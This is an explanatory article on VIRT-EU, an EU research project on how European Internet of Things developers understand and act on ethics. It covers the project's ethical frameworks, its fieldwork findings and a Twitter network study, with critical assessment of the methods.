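# VIRT-EU: Irina Shklovski's project on values and ethics among European technology developers

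## What was VIRT-EU, and what did it mean by ethics?

VIRT-EU (Values and Ethics in Innovation for Responsible Technology in Europe) was a research project about the ethics of people who design internet-connected devices. Irina Shklovski of the IT University of Copenhagen coordinated it. It ran from January 2017 to December 2019 on about €2 million from Horizon 2020, the European Union's research programme at the time. Ethnographers, network scientists, lawyers and designers from six organisations studied how engineers, designers and founders in small European companies dealt with ethical questions, and then made tools to help them. The project called the people it studied "developers".

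Their products belong to the Internet of Things (IoT), which consists of physical objects with sensors and a network connection that collect and send data. One example is CloudPets, a "smart" teddy bear. The company stored millions of conversations between parents and children online, where outsiders could easily access them, according to *Immersive ethics tool helps developers avoid Internet of Things dystopia* from CORDIS, the EU's information service on the research it funds. Someone chose to put a microphone in the toy and decided how to store and protect the recordings, but a parent in a shop could see none of this. Shklovski and Memić (2018), in *Mid-term Report*, give a similar example of an Amazon Echo speaker that recorded a snippet of a private conversation and sent it to someone in the owner's contact list. They argue that as data collection becomes less visible, more of the ethical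 decision falls to whoever builds the device.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), which governs how organisations handle personal data, passed in April 2016 and began to apply on 25 May 2018, almost halfway through the project. VIRT-EU's researchers welcomed regulation but thought it came too late in a product's life to be enough on its own, so they wanted to reach developers who were still designing. An abstract for a talk on the project, published by DUB (2017), a human-computer interaction group at the University of Washington, described regulation of data use after the fact as "necessary but not sufficient".

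### Partners, people and objectives

The grant, number 732027, came from a 2016 call for responsible research in information technology. The contributions CORDIS lists for the six partners total €1,999,951.25.

| Partner | EU contribution | Main work |
|---|---|---|
| IT University of Copenhagen | €534,087.50 | Coordination, fieldwork, network analysis, some design |
| London School of Economics (LSE) | €415,068.75 | Fieldwork among developers |
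| Politecnico di Torino | €295,008.75 | Legal research, impact assessment |
| Uppsala University | €284,161.25 | Network analysis and the software for it |
| Copenhagen Institute of Interaction Design | €267,500.00 | Design of the tools |
| Open Rights Group | €204,125.00 | Review of regulations and companies' privacy policies, hosting of the results |

Open Rights Group, a British digital-rights organisation, promised in VIRT-EU's *D6.3 Service Package 2* (2020) to keep the project's results online for at least three years.

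Shklovski works on information privacy, social networks and self-tracking, and on the powerlessness people feel when companies collect data about them on a massive scale. According to her University of Copenhagen profile, she is interested in how people get used to "creepy" everyday technologies and believes the remedy requires changes in how designers and developers are educated. She moved to that university after the project, and CORDIS's *The ethics of designing smart devices* lists her as professor of communication and computing there. Alison Powell was principal investigator at LSE. Funda Ustek-Spilda and Sebastián Lehuedé worked with her there, according to LSE's *Virt-EU*. Alessandro Mantelero, a legal scholar, was in charge at Torino. He had already argued in a 2016 article that privacy assessments should cover ethical and social effects as well as data security.

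The IT University of Copenhagen coordinated VIRT-EU, according to the grant record and the project's own reports. A page from the Nexa Center, a Politecnico research centre that handled part of the project's publicity, incorrectly states that a Politecnico department led VIRT-EU.

Shklovski, Ustek-Spilda and colleagues (2019), in *Final Report*, set out four objectives:

- to find out how IoT developers understand ethics and act on it;
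- to develop a Privacy, Ethical and Social Impact Assessment (PESIA), a questionnaire that goes beyond legal compliance;
- to design self-assessment tools together with developers;
- to build "collective and social resilience against hyper-individualist notions of ethics".

In 2018 Shklovski and Memić had described the fourth aim as testing the prototypes under European data protection rules, and had mentioned resilience only as a general goal. It is much easier to check whether a test took place than to say when a society has become resilient against a notion of ethics. Shklovski and colleagues concede that a small EU project could not change the world, and describe the tools as a foundation for later action.

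### Ethics as values in action

The project's working definition of ethics was "values in action taken in contexts – within power relationships and constraints". Shklovski and Memić first treated ethics as the process of applying values in conduct, so that what a designer does with users' data matters as much as what she says about privacy, and then added power to the definition. The owner of an Echo, for example, cannot inspect what it does and has to trust its makers. They therefore have power over her, which gives them obligations to her. The makers in turn answer to investors, clients and managers.

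This definition is useful to an ethnographer because it makes ethics observable. According to CORDIS's *VIRTEU the ethical challenge of IoT*, the project assumed that designers are already negotiating ethics when they argue about which tools to use and how to handle data. VIRT-EU's *Ethics & Values*, a page for developers, gives the example of choosing a battery, which may or may not reflect a concern for sustainability.

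The definition does not distinguish good values from bad ones. A founder who sells users' location data to grow faster is also putting a value into action. Shklovski and colleagues insist that "there are morally right and wrong positions", so they need another way to tell them apart. The project relied on the values in international human rights charters for its legal work and combined three ethical theories for everything else.

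### Virtue, capabilities and care

VIRT-EU started from virtue ethics, which is concerned with what kind of person one should be. In the Aristotelian tradition, a person measures her actions against a good life as a whole (*eudaimonia*, often translated as flourishing) and uses practical wisdom, gained through experience, to judge what honesty or courage requires in a particular case. This approach suited people who already talked about purpose and good intentions, and it gave the researchers a reason to ask individuals about their values.

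Shklovski and Memić came to think that virtue ethics puts too much responsibility on the individual. For the philosopher Alasdair MacIntyre, a virtuous person knows the right way to act in a given context and also wants to act that way. A developer of a new kind of device often cannot know the right way to act, or she knows it but the paying client wants something else. If virtue is all there is to ethics, her failure looks like a personal one. The anthropologists Susanna Trnka and Catherine Trundle use the term "responsibilisation" for this pattern, in which institutions shift their obligations onto individuals. The criticism is a little hard on MacIntyre, who wrote at length about the social milieu, the project's term, taken from him, for the setting in which people learn which virtues are possible for them. It is fairer as a criticism of how technology companies talk about virtue than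 of virtue ethics at its best.

The capabilities approach adds a concern with what a person can really do. The economist Amartya Sen calls the things a person manages to do or be "functionings", and defines her capability as the combinations of functionings that are feasible for her. Capability is thus a kind of freedom. Two designers with the same convictions have different capabilities if one lives on savings and the other has an investor who expects a launch in spring. The philosopher Martha Nussbaum added a list of ten central capabilities that everyone needs for a life with dignity, with a threshold for each. Where people fall below the threshold, she speaks of a "tragic choice", in which every available option wrongs somebody.

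Shklovski and Memić draw two lessons for developers. A team should work out which few principles it will not compromise on, because it will have to compromise on many others. It should also notice that designers pass their own constraints on to users, since a decision made under pressure limits what users can do with the product. The first lesson stretches Nussbaum's idea somewhat, since her thresholds concern what a society owes each person, not what a company wants to preserve in its product.

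In both theories a person still decides alone, and Shklovski and Memić found little in either about obligations to others, so they turned to care ethics. The political theorist Joan Tronto counts as care everything people do to maintain and repair their world so that they can live in it as well as possible. People who take this view ask who depends on whom, who does the upkeep and whose view is missing. Annemarie Mol's contrast between a "logic of choice" and a "logic of care" can be applied to design. Under the logic of choice, a company presents a consent form, the user ticks it, and responsibility for whatever follows passes to her. Under the logic of care, the company keeps looking after the people who use its product, and when something goes wrong it admits the problem and tries again. Shklovski and Memić like that this approach doesn't involve guilt. That probably helps in a workshop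 with anxious developers, but a family whose recordings have leaked may reasonably want somebody to be at fault.

### A children's smartwatch

The project made a four-minute animation about Leo, a product designer at a start-up that is building a smartwatch for children. Leo wants to do the right thing, faces the money troubles of a start-up, and wonders how his watch will affect the world. When the researchers reviewed four real trackers for children, they found that only one came with information on how the data were gathered or stored. Germany had banned the sale of some children's smartwatches because parents could use them to listen in on lessons.

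Suppose Leo has to decide whether to let parents switch on the watch's microphone remotely. Using virtue ethics, he asks whether an honest and considerate designer would let a parent listen without the child knowing, and he thinks such a designer would not.

The next question in the capabilities approach is whether he is free to act on that. Perhaps the cheapest ready-made module includes remote listening, the company has money for four more months, and a competitor already advertises the feature. Leo would then do better to look for another supplier or a more patient investor, or to press for a rule that binds his competitors too, than to examine his conscience again. The same question applies to the child. A watch that she cannot silence limits what she can do, and her ability to talk privately with a friend may be the thing that Leo refuses to compromise on.

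A developer applying care ethics would consider people who never bought a watch, such as the teacher and classmates whose voices the microphone picks up. The developer would also take the parents' worry seriously and ask who will fix security holes three years after the sale.

Leo now has better questions, but he has no rule for when the parents' worry conflicts with the child's privacy. The team accepted this. VIRT-EU (2019) describes value conflicts as inherent in technology development and offers its tools to help people discuss them. The theory also loses its focus on the user's freedom when it is presented to developers. The *Ethics & Values* page describes capabilities as the parts of a product that its makers care about but cannot yet influence.

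### The case against consequentialism

Consequentialism holds that the rightness of an act depends on its outcomes. Shklovski and colleagues regard it as the default among technologists and see it in talk of efficiency, optimisation, and costs and benefits. They trace this default to the philosopher James Moor's "just consequentialism" in computer ethics and to Clayton Christensen's theory of disruptive innovation, which in their account gave innovators a reason to weigh risks and leave older regulation behind. Shklovski and Memić argue that anyone who wants to calculate outcomes has to define harm, decide whose harm counts, and include small annoyances and deaths in the same calculation. This becomes intractable, so people simplify it. Their favourite example is the trolley problem as the press applies it to self-driving cars, which asks only who should die, whereas they would rather ask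 how the situation arose.

The fourth objective targets "hyper-individualist" ethics, which treats moral questions as choices that individuals make alone. The evidence here is mostly about law. Shklovski and colleagues cite critics who say that the GDPR almost entirely overlooks group privacy, and they argue that the overuse of consent has made consent meaningless.

The two complaints are less closely connected than the project supposed. Consequentialism is not confined to individuals. If location data lets insurers charge a whole neighbourhood more, a consequentialist counts that effect even if every resident ticked a consent box. She can also judge laws, funding rules and technical standards by their effects, and consider how a lack of time or money limits a developer's options. Asking how the car came to face its dreadful choice means asking about the effects of earlier decisions. Consent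 is based more on the ideal of autonomy than on weighing outcomes, and Shklovski and colleagues themselves call the GDPR's principle of self-determination an example of "virtuous thinking". Consequentialists can also give an account of virtue. *What Does Virtue Have to Do with Consequences?*, an essay in *Oxford Studies in Normative Ethics*, describes Julia Driver's view that virtues are simply dispositions that systematically produce good consequences, whatever the person's motives.

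The argument about method is stronger. Five people in a start-up cannot estimate how constant tracking affects children as they grow up. A consequentialist would probably tell them to follow habits and rules that tend to turn out well, and would then need something like the project's vocabulary too. This is a good reason to give developers questions about character, freedom and care, but it leaves open whether outcomes are what ultimately matter.

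### The later statement on "technology for good"

The team returned to the framework in 2022 with *Addressing ethical gaps in ‘Technology for Good’*, published in *Big Data & Society* by Powell, Ustek-Spilda, Lehuedé and Shklovski. The paper draws on fieldwork from 2017 to 2020 among start-ups that gave their products a social purpose. (Its funding note prints a different grant number, 727040, but the people and field sites are VIRT-EU's.) It describes three gaps between ethical talk and what happens in such companies.

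The first is that people attribute virtue to individuals and overlook the business around them. An interface designer at a trade show said that marketing managers "interrupt" designers who have ethics in mind, because the managers want more data and more sales. At an accelerator, a programme that trains and funds new companies, a presenter listed some principles and told founders who had none, "you can fake the ones here".

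Powell and colleagues also object to the idea that founders are free to act on good intentions. Some founders went two years without pay, which others took as proof of dedication, though few people can afford to do it. Women discussed how to look like serious candidates for investment while visibly pregnant, and those who made products for women's health struggled to convince investors of the benefit.

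The remaining gap is between intentions and later outcomes. One participant wanted to "black-box" ethics early in development by having software trigger tree planting automatically once the code reached certain levels. That decision would then be fixed in advance, and nobody would reconsider it when circumstances changed.

The paper proposes two remedies: treating care as continuing work that a company must make room for, and strengthening organisations' capability to take part in public debate and answer criticism long after a design decision. It does not report testing either. It is milder about consequences than the project had been, recommending care and capability "in combination with considerations of virtue and consequence". The theory is loose in places. For example, the paper lists consequentialism as an example of deontological ethics, the duty-based tradition that philosophers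 usually contrast with consequentialism.

Powell and colleagues acknowledge their own part in the problem. An earlier paper from the project had described a limited range of "action positions", the ways developers saw what they could do about ethics, without explaining how it came to be so limited. In the field, the researchers had often opened conversations by saying they were interested in ethics or asking whether people had met any ethical issues at work. They came to think that this made ethics seem urgent to the person they were talking to, and they noticed participants recasting past decisions as ethical ones.

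## How did the developers it followed deal with ethics?

Many of the developers whom VIRT-EU's researchers met thought that ethics was important but did not see what they could do about it. The main account of them is *Engaging with ethics in Internet of Things* (Ustek-Spilda, Powell and Nemorin, 2019), which Shklovski did not co-write. Over two years, the fieldworkers made more than 100 visits in London, Barcelona, Geneva, Copenhagen and Belgrade. They went to meetups, trade shows and hackathons, followed an accelerator programme, interviewed founders and ran design workshops. They chose small companies because these have few lawyers or administrators to spare for an ethical assessment, and because their future is so uncertain that most start-ups are generally expected to fail within two years of launch.

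The team coded their notes and interviews, labelling passages by theme. After the first year of fieldwork, they coded for the ways people expressed ethics, and then for where people stood within their social milieu. When the 2018 material came in, they coded a third time for action positions and found three, which they called the Disengaged, the Pragmatist and the Idealist.

### Disengaged, Pragmatist and Idealist

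People in the Disengaged position see little use for ethics beyond obeying the law, usually because they are short of time and money. A co-founder of a company that puts sensors into sportswear said she was open to the subject, but that investors "do not care about ethics" and want to see products. Her company was trying to "aggressively raise money" to stay afloat until the next investment round. Others said that ethical deliberation slowed down creative work, or assumed that they could repair any damage in the next version. At a round table in London, a designer recommended thinking about ethics from the outset, but he expected people who asked difficult questions to lose their jobs. He said that Google had hired an ethicist and soon fired him for asking too many, which may or may not be true.

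Once the GDPR applied, people in this position explained privacy as a matter of compliance. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues support this with evidence from the London IoT meetup group. In nearly 90 meetings over ten years, ethics was a topic only once, while meetings about GDPR compliance were much more common. According to Shklovski and colleagues, ethics came up when VIRT-EU's own team presented its work there. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues do not mention this.

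The count also depends on how ethics is defined. The project's Twitter study classed hashtags about the GDPR, cybersecurity and open-source software as ethics. By that definition, the London group had discussed ethics repeatedly.

Pragmatists take up ethics where it serves the business. At a London showcase in May 2018, several companies had decided to remove personal details from their data to comply with the GDPR. (The paper uses the word "de-anonymise", but the context shows that it means "anonymise".) A developer at an industrial start-up explained that without responsibility for personal data, they did not have to "do ethics". The researchers heard much more about how to anonymise data than about why. Anonymising data may benefit customers whatever the company's motive, but the developer's reasoning leaves out harms to groups that can happen even when the data contains no names, such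 as higher insurance prices for a whole neighbourhood.

The most candid Pragmatist, whom the paper calls John, was the chief executive of a start-up that provided solar-powered batteries to poor rural people so that they could keep their mobile devices running. On its website, the company promised "Power for All" and cited the United Nations' development goals. John said he had looked for a country with a dense rural population and found that India's was larger than those of the next ten countries combined. He believed in an obligation to care for other people, but he had started the company to make money and said, "to be honest, I'm a capitalist". He thought an organisation that tries to be both a charity and a business does neither well.

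Other developers told the researchers that privacy won customers' trust and that environmental principles helped attract funding. Some wondered whether this was "ethics washing", but reasoned that social good as a by-product was better than nothing. That view is reasonable as long as the profitable choice is also the good one. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues do not describe what John did when the two conflicted, though we would have learned more about him from that than from his motives.

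Idealists want to put their values into the product even if they lose business. The owner of a design studio in Amsterdam resisted adding facial recognition to his products, although clients found it "cool" or "cutting-edge". A woman who had created a wearable device for people with speech difficulties could have earned income from the entertainment industry, but she did not want the industry to use it because she had founded the company to help vulnerable people. A developer of wildlife trackers worried that somebody might adapt them to follow humans.

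Some Idealists had broader aims. Marcus, who had worked in technology and design for over twenty years, wanted to decentralise networks so that citizens could control their own data. He traced this to growing up in Germany near Strasbourg, where the border was "never really there". The refusals are better evidence of idealism than Marcus's outlook because the developers gave something up by refusing, although the paper relies on their own accounts.

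One person can hold more than one position. Some people took part in "disruptive" meetups and online forums while keeping a steady job at a company with a conventional attitude to ethics. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues therefore describe the positions as "not determinate, but situational", and add that there are other positions besides these.

### The trust mark

The researchers watched an idealistic group become steadily more pragmatic. The group wanted to create a trust mark, a label showing buyers that a connected device met ethical standards for, among other things, how its maker handled personal data and how sustainable its materials were. The effort began in London and drew people from across Europe. At a meeting in March 2017, one participant said that "fundamental human values must be preserved and respected" and called for a new social contract, and the others seemed to agree.

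Ustek-Spilda and colleagues observed five workshops over two years. Software developers, mostly young or middle-aged white men, outnumbered everyone else and spoke loudest. They warned that businesses would ignore the mark unless it centred on business concerns. They argued for features such as security and resisted principles that could have undermined existing business practices. When the group voted on how to assess products, the developers chose a detailed checklist of actions rather than questions that might have made a company think harder. In May 2018 one developer said that a group can create as many ethical principles as it likes, but they are pointless if nobody can follow them. By July the group had replaced the entire privacy section with the GDPR's principles.

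Money was also a problem, because a certification scheme would have been expensive and the people involved were volunteers. In December 2018 the project renamed itself Better IoT, after the Mozilla Foundation and ThingsCon, a European community of IoT practitioners, announced their own mark. By the end of 2019 Better IoT had replaced certification with a free online self-assessment. A developer answers questions about privacy, security, interoperability, life cycle, transparency, ownership and openness, and receives a report with some advice. Shklovski and colleagues conclude that the resulting assessment mostly measures the legal liability of design decisions.

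The self-assessment was a poor outcome for buyers because it depended on the honesty of the company filling it in, whereas a certificate would have given them an outsider's judgement of the device. Companies already had to follow the GDPR, so a voluntary promise to respect its principles added little.

The researchers judge the software developers somewhat harshly, however. An inspector needs criteria she can check, and it is hard to check whether a company has engaged deeply with a question. Even if the group had kept all its original principles, it would have lacked the money to inspect products. The stronger complaint is that the largest profession in the group decided what counted as practical, and the group reduced its ambitions for the mark accordingly.

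### Manifestos, and hopes that someone else will fix it

Other developers and designers put their ideals into manifestos. In *Calling for a Revolution*, Fritsch, Shklovski and Douglas-Jones (2018) analysed 28 documents published in Europe between 2010 and 2017, which they found through interviews, fieldwork, online searches and a web form for submissions. Only seven of the documents call themselves manifestos. The others share features of the genre, such as declaring a crisis, calling forcefully for change or listing directions for responsible design.

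The three researchers first read every document line by line and made a table of themes. They then looked for words that different writers used with different meanings, such as "open". Finally, they looked for themes that appeared without their usual words, as in passages about control that never mention "control".

Thirteen of the documents question the computer scientist Mark Weiser's 1991 ideal of technology that is everywhere and invisible. At least half raise concerns about sustainability, for example that a device becomes useless when its maker stops updating the software. Several call for open hardware, software and standards, but none call for open data, perhaps out of respect for privacy.

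Most writers expect designers and developers to address ethics in their daily work, and no document explicitly calls for political or judicial change. VIRT-EU criticised this "responsibilisation" in its discussion of virtue ethics, but here the developers were placing the responsibility on themselves. The sample cannot show how worried developers were in general, because the researchers selected documents partly for the sense of crisis they expressed.

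In conversation, developers were readier to leave the problem to others. Ustek-Spilda, Powell and colleagues (2019), in *Peril v. Promise*, a short paper that Shklovski co-wrote, describe three expectations about what will make IoT ethical:

- Technology will sort itself out. The risks are high because IoT is new, and technical solutions will arrive as it matures.
- More regulation is needed, because companies will not restrain themselves unless they have to.
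- Conscious consumers and developers will push for ethical products.

Developers who held the last of these views often admitted that people in subcontracted jobs or unstable start-ups could not challenge much, and quickly went back to talking about consumers. The paper criticizes all three expectations for postponing ethical decisions and shifting responsibility to someone else.

That is fair to people who wait for technology to repair itself, but less fair to those who ask for regulation. Shklovski and colleagues report that some developers feared a company spending money on ethics would lose out to competitors that did not. A law that binds everyone removes that disadvantage. If the setting prevents a founder from acting well, it is sensible to ask legislators to change it.

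EU law has since moved in this direction. Since September 2025, the Data Act has let users obtain the data their connected products generate. The Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited security flaws since September 2026 and, under the timetable set at its adoption, will require secure design and security updates from December 2027. A developer who equates ethics with legal duty therefore has more to do than in 2018, although neither law determines whether a product such as a teddy bear should have a microphone.

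### An accelerator, a women's network and fifty companies' documents

From September to December 2018 the researchers followed a London accelerator for social ventures, companies that aim to do good and make a profit. They attended seminars and business workshops and followed three companies that a social venture capital firm had funded. People there tended to assume that a product with a good purpose was ethical. Discussions of market share, customer retention and equity percentages also influenced how far founders thought they could keep to their values. Shklovski and colleagues ask what then happens to problems that are unprofitable to solve, or that affect too few people for a solution to grow. A founder who has learned to judge her work by its growth might abandon a small group of users without feeling she had given up her purpose.

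The researchers also attended monthly meetups of Women of Wearables, a network with which they organised events. Most participants wanted to learn about funding, women investors and products for women's health. When ethics came up, they talked about privacy and sustainability, but also about bias against women founders, funders and developers in technology. The researchers rarely if ever heard this subject discussed at the male-dominated meetups and accelerators. Within the network, supporting companies led by women became an ethical stance in itself. The comparison shows that what people count as an ethical problem depends partly on who is present.

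Open Rights Group looked for ethical values in the terms of service, privacy policies and marketing of fifty EU-based IoT companies. It compared these documents with the values that LSE's fieldworkers had recorded and those that Politecnico di Torino had found in regulators' decisions. The legal documents contained little evidence of values. Several companies had no privacy policy, even though some of their websites used Google Analytics to track visitors. The policies that did exist were often generically worded.

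Marketing was more informative, but its purpose is to sell. Consumer companies often presented self-surveillance as good for the user, and companies that sold to other businesses mostly promised efficiency. Few companies explained before a sale how the product would collect and use data. Even a consumer who reads everything available cannot tell which products are ethical, which is a problem for developers who hope that conscious consumers will reward such products.

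### How much does the setting explain?

Ustek-Spilda and colleagues conclude that developers have virtuous intentions but that their social milieu limits what they can do. They see these constraints as part of the milieu itself rather than as obstacles a determined person could remove. The sportswear founder, the trust mark and the contrast between Women of Wearables and other meetups all support this conclusion.

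The fieldwork for *Echoes of Ethics across Europe* (Fritsch, 2021), a doctoral thesis from the project, covered 24 events in nine cities and 37 interviews. In February 2017, Fritsch went from booth to booth at a start-up fair in Barcelona, and many developers fell silent when she asked about ethics. Some participants told her that ethics was "too slow" for such events. One developer later emailed to thank her for their conversation, saying that he felt strongly about the subject and had the sense that "no one else ever talks about it".

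Fritsch soon found practitioners who did at ThingsCon's conferences and small evening salons, where they met to discuss what responsible IoT would mean. An engineer at a salon in Berlin signed a card "Disillusioned IoT Architect" and later told her that he did not want to build his "children's information prison". So people in the industry were concerned about ethics, but a trade fair was a bad place to express it.

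ThingsCon's members also blamed the system more openly than the manifestos had. One called fast, venture-funded capitalism and its focus on growth an ethical problem. A ThingsCon founder repeated an argument he had heard at a conference, that when people realised cars kill, they asked for new laws, not ethics training for drivers. The disillusioned engineer also wanted regulation, but feared rules so demanding that only very rich companies could comply. Fritsch sought out people who made explicit claims about ethics, so her thesis does not show how common such views were.

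There are several reasons to be cautious about the larger claim. Much of the evidence consists of developers' explanations of their own conduct, and a developer who cares little about ethics may find it convenient to say that investors do not care. John did not say that anyone had forced him to put money first. Ustek-Spilda and colleagues also met some people who were unwilling to discuss ethics. The Idealists worked in the same industry and still turned business down. The researchers answer that a milieu does not dictate what people do and that the Idealists show how much room it leaves. This is plausible, but it weakens the claim, because something other than the milieu must then explain why one designer refuses facial recognition and another installs it.

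The paper reports that disengagement was especially common among people who had raised money from private investors, as one would expect if the setting mattered. It gives no figures for this or for how many people held each position, though they would have helped. The researchers also did not systematically follow the same founders before and after an investment, which would be the natural way to test whether people's positions change with the situation.

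The choice of cities also limits what the findings can show. The main paper names five cities, but 19 of its 22 dated field notes come from London and none from Geneva or Copenhagen. Shklovski and colleagues say that distance and budget limited their work in Barcelona. They picked Amsterdam as a second base because it had many people with alternative ideas about IoT, which helped them find Idealists but makes it a poor place to estimate how many there are. They justify the focus on London with online data that confirmed its importance as a hub. This is a good reason to study London, but it does not show that developers elsewhere behave the same way.

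The researchers wanted to change the people they were studying. They gave talks, organised events and took part in the trust mark's meetings, and some of them later acknowledged that their questions had prompted people to recast old decisions as ethical ones. This probably made ethics seem more prominent than it otherwise would have been, which casts more doubt on the developers' professed concern than on the finding that they seldom discussed ethics unprompted. The fieldwork gives good reason to think that settings affect what developers talk about and which proposals get through a meeting. It provides much less evidence about whether the same people would build different products with more time and money.

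Shklovski later studied engineers working on artificial intelligence (AI), who similarly wanted something definite to rely on. They were unsure how to recognise ethical problems or what to do about them, and they wanted to establish who was responsible for what so that people could hold the right party to account. *Addressing Ethical Dilemmas in AI Listening to the Engineers*, a related report, lists their main concerns as documentation and transparency, explainability, accountability, and governance. The later work is more favourable to this wish for certainty than VIRT-EU was to the trust mark's tick-boxes. It describes familiar engineering practices as "nodes of certainty" from which people can act responsibly, provided they also have the time and freedom to doubt whether accepted practice is right.

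## Did a shared interest in ethics bring developers together?

On Twitter, people in European IoT who spoke up about ethics were slightly more likely to follow others who did, but living in the same country seemed to matter about twice as much. Ustek-Spilda, Vega and colleagues (2020), in *A Twitter-Based Study of the European Internet of Things*, describe this as no effect of ethics, which is a stronger claim than their data support.

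According to VIRT-EU's page on its quantitative methods, the team had planned to identify important people through fieldwork, then use online data around them to find others to interview. It had also planned to track how public discussion of IoT and ethics changed over three years. According to Shklovski's *First Year Completion Report* (2018), the team considered Twitter, LinkedIn and Meetup, a site for organising local events. It dropped LinkedIn because people used it to find jobs and collaborators more than for discussion, and because its data were hard to collect automatically.

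### From millions of tweets to 103 people

For more than a year the team collected tweets containing the hashtag #IoT. There were about 8.5 million between mid-May and mid-November 2017 alone, but they were of little use. Automated accounts, including traffic cameras in Brazil, produced many of them. Few tweets carried a location, and nobody outside Twitter knew how the company sampled the tweets it provided. Many people also discussed IoT without using the hashtag. Shklovski and Memić reported that bots dominated the results when the researchers tried to detect discussion groups automatically. Software for finding topics did badly on such short texts, even after the team combined tweets into longer ones.

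The researchers therefore picked people by hand. They went to events in eleven countries, read manifestos published by developers and designers, and checked which accounts others mentioned or retweeted most around IoT events. People could be included for organising events, writing a manifesto or being recommended by another participant. By mid to late 2018 the researchers had a list of 108 "seed actors", of whom 103 had valid Twitter accounts. The list leans towards start-ups and small companies because the project focused on them.

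The team recorded each person's country and professional background, and scored their interest in ethics as high, middle or low. High meant that someone actively discussed values such as privacy, security or accountability and retweeted people who raised ethical concerns. Low meant that they rarely or never did. The researchers had met some of these people, but scored others only on what they did online.

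Counting retweets may have made ethics look more important than it was. People mostly retweet accounts they follow, so a developer who follows several outspoken critics of surveillance has more chances to earn a high score. The score may therefore partly measure the connections it was supposed to explain.

From the seeds' lists of followers and of accounts they followed, the team built three networks:

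| Network | Accounts | Ties | Who is included |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 319,445 | 424,781 | The seeds and everyone who followed them or whom they followed |
| Reduced | 51,580 | 156,916 | The seeds and accounts connected to at least two of them |
| Consolidated | 103 | 1,360 | The seeds only |

The team tested its hypotheses on the smallest network because it had background information only on the seeds. About 98% of the follows in that network were mutual, so its 1,360 ties connect only about 690 pairs of people.

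### How much did ethics matter?

Ustek-Spilda and colleagues used a measure called nominal assortativity, which shows how far people connect with others in the same category:

r = (share of ties within groups − share expected by chance) / (1 − share expected by chance)

If every tie stays within a group, r is 1. It is about 0 if people connect without regard to the groups, and negative if they favour people from other groups. With two groups of equal size and equally many ties, chance alone would put 50% of ties within groups. In that case, an r of 0.16 means that 58% of ties are within groups, because (0.58 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.16.

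| Attribute | Hypothesis | r | Ties within groups, if there were two equal groups |
|---|---|---|---|
| Country | People in the same country connect more | 0.16 | 58% |
| Interest in ethics | People with a similar interest connect more | 0.08 | 54% |
| Professional background | People with different backgrounds connect more, so r is negative | 0.05 | 52.5% |

The percentages only give a sense of scale. The seeds came from about a dozen countries, so fewer than half of the ties would fall within a country by chance. If that share were 25%, an r of 0.16 would mean that 37% of the ties were within a country.

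The researchers consider their hypothesis about country weakly supported. They had expected designers and software developers to seek each other out for business reasons, but r for background was slightly positive instead of negative. They conclude that activity in ethical discussions "does not play any role in the connection process". However, r for ethics was 0.08, which is in the direction they predicted and half the value they accept as weak support for country.

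The paper reports no significance test and no comparison with a network with randomly shuffled labels, so it gives no statistical reason to accept one result and dismiss the other. As a rough estimate, with two groups and about 690 connected pairs, shuffling the labels would typically move r by about 0.04 (one divided by the square root of 690). By that standard, 0.16 is unlikely to be luck, 0.05 could easily be, and 0.08 is borderline. The measure also ignores the order of the scores. It counts a tie between a high scorer and a middle scorer as a mismatch, just like a tie between high and low, so it may miss some similarity.

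A bigger reason for doubt is that the project had earlier found the opposite. In July 2018, with 112 people on the list, Shklovski and Memić reported that interest in ethics had the highest assortativity of the three attributes, and described a "small but relevant effect" of shared attitudes towards ethics. Assortativity was 0.062 for background and −0.042 for country, the negative figure suggesting that people slightly preferred to follow those abroad. The network was already about the same size, with roughly 1,400 ties. The team may have changed who was on the list or corrected some labels, but the 2020 paper does not explain the reversal. Neither ranking deserves much confidence if modest revisions to a hand-made list can reverse it.

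Even a reliable figure would be weak evidence of shared values. Developers follow competitors, customers and event organisers, and someone who cares about privacy may follow a company because she distrusts it. The seeds were prominent people in a small field who had other reasons to follow each other. Because the study looked at follows at one point in time, it could not show whether people connected because they cared about ethics or came to care about it through their connections. The offline gatherings are better evidence, since ThingsCon's salons and the trust mark's workshops brought people together specifically to discuss responsible technology, although they attracted only part of the industry.

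### Were these the right people?

Ustek-Spilda and colleagues checked their choice of seeds in two ways. First, they looked at the forty hashtags the seeds used most and judged that all but five were directly related to IoT. That is generous, because the forty include #leadership, #management, #marketing, #infographic, #fintech and #crypto.

They also checked whether they had missed anyone important. The 100 most-followed accounts in both the full and the reduced network were all seeds, which they took as a sign that the selection was sound. But this result follows almost automatically from how they built the networks. They had collected only the seeds' own ties, so a seed appears with thousands of followers, while an outsider with a million followers can appear with at most 103. Almost any 103 reasonably popular accounts would have passed this check. Ranking the outsiders by how many seeds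 followed them would have been more informative, and the same data allowed it.

### What they tweeted about

The team also examined what the seeds discussed, using their tweets and retweets from 17 July to 19 September 2018. Some were unrelated to IoT, including a seed's tweet about climate research that drew retweets and mentions from more than 2,000 users. To filter these out, the researchers sorted more than 400 hashtags by hand and built a separate network for each of twelve topics, including ethics, business, technologies and regulations.

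Studies of Twitter usually connect two people when one mentions the other. Here that gave only 216 interactions, too few to analyse, so the team inferred more. Suppose Anna tweets about data protection, and Ben, who follows her, has tweeted about it too. The study then connects them on that topic, even if they have never exchanged a word. This added 852 interactions, about four-fifths of the total. Such a tie shows only that Ben could have seen Anna's tweet. Because it also requires Ben to follow Anna, the topic networks partly repeat the follower network.

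The ethics network had 16 people and 39 ties, the business network had 14 people and 32 ties, and the technologies network had 26 people and 68 ties. The ethics and business networks each had about a third of their possible ties, so people who tweeted about ethics were no more closely connected than those who tweeted about business. The ethics category was broad enough that a company could be counted in it for advertising a security product.

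Those who discussed ethics did not form a separate circle. Many people active on other topics also tweeted about technologies and their applications, and two groups of five or six people were connected across six and seven topics. Shklovski and colleagues describe the same data differently, as a set of sub-fields with little overlap apart from general talk about IoT. The paper's summary of all topics combined can't settle which description is right, because it makes the group look more tightly connected than it was. The summary gives 438 ties and should count each connected pair once, but 438 is the sum of the ties in the twelve topics, so some pairs are counted several times.

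### Meetup and the choice of London

Rossi, Magnani and colleagues (2019) searched Meetup for European groups concerned with IoT and found 220, with 32,967 members and 2,386 events between 2011 and January 2019. In *Observing the Tech, Using Meetup Data to Study the Evolution of IoT*, they used the data to study how the field had developed, and did not examine members' interest in ethics.

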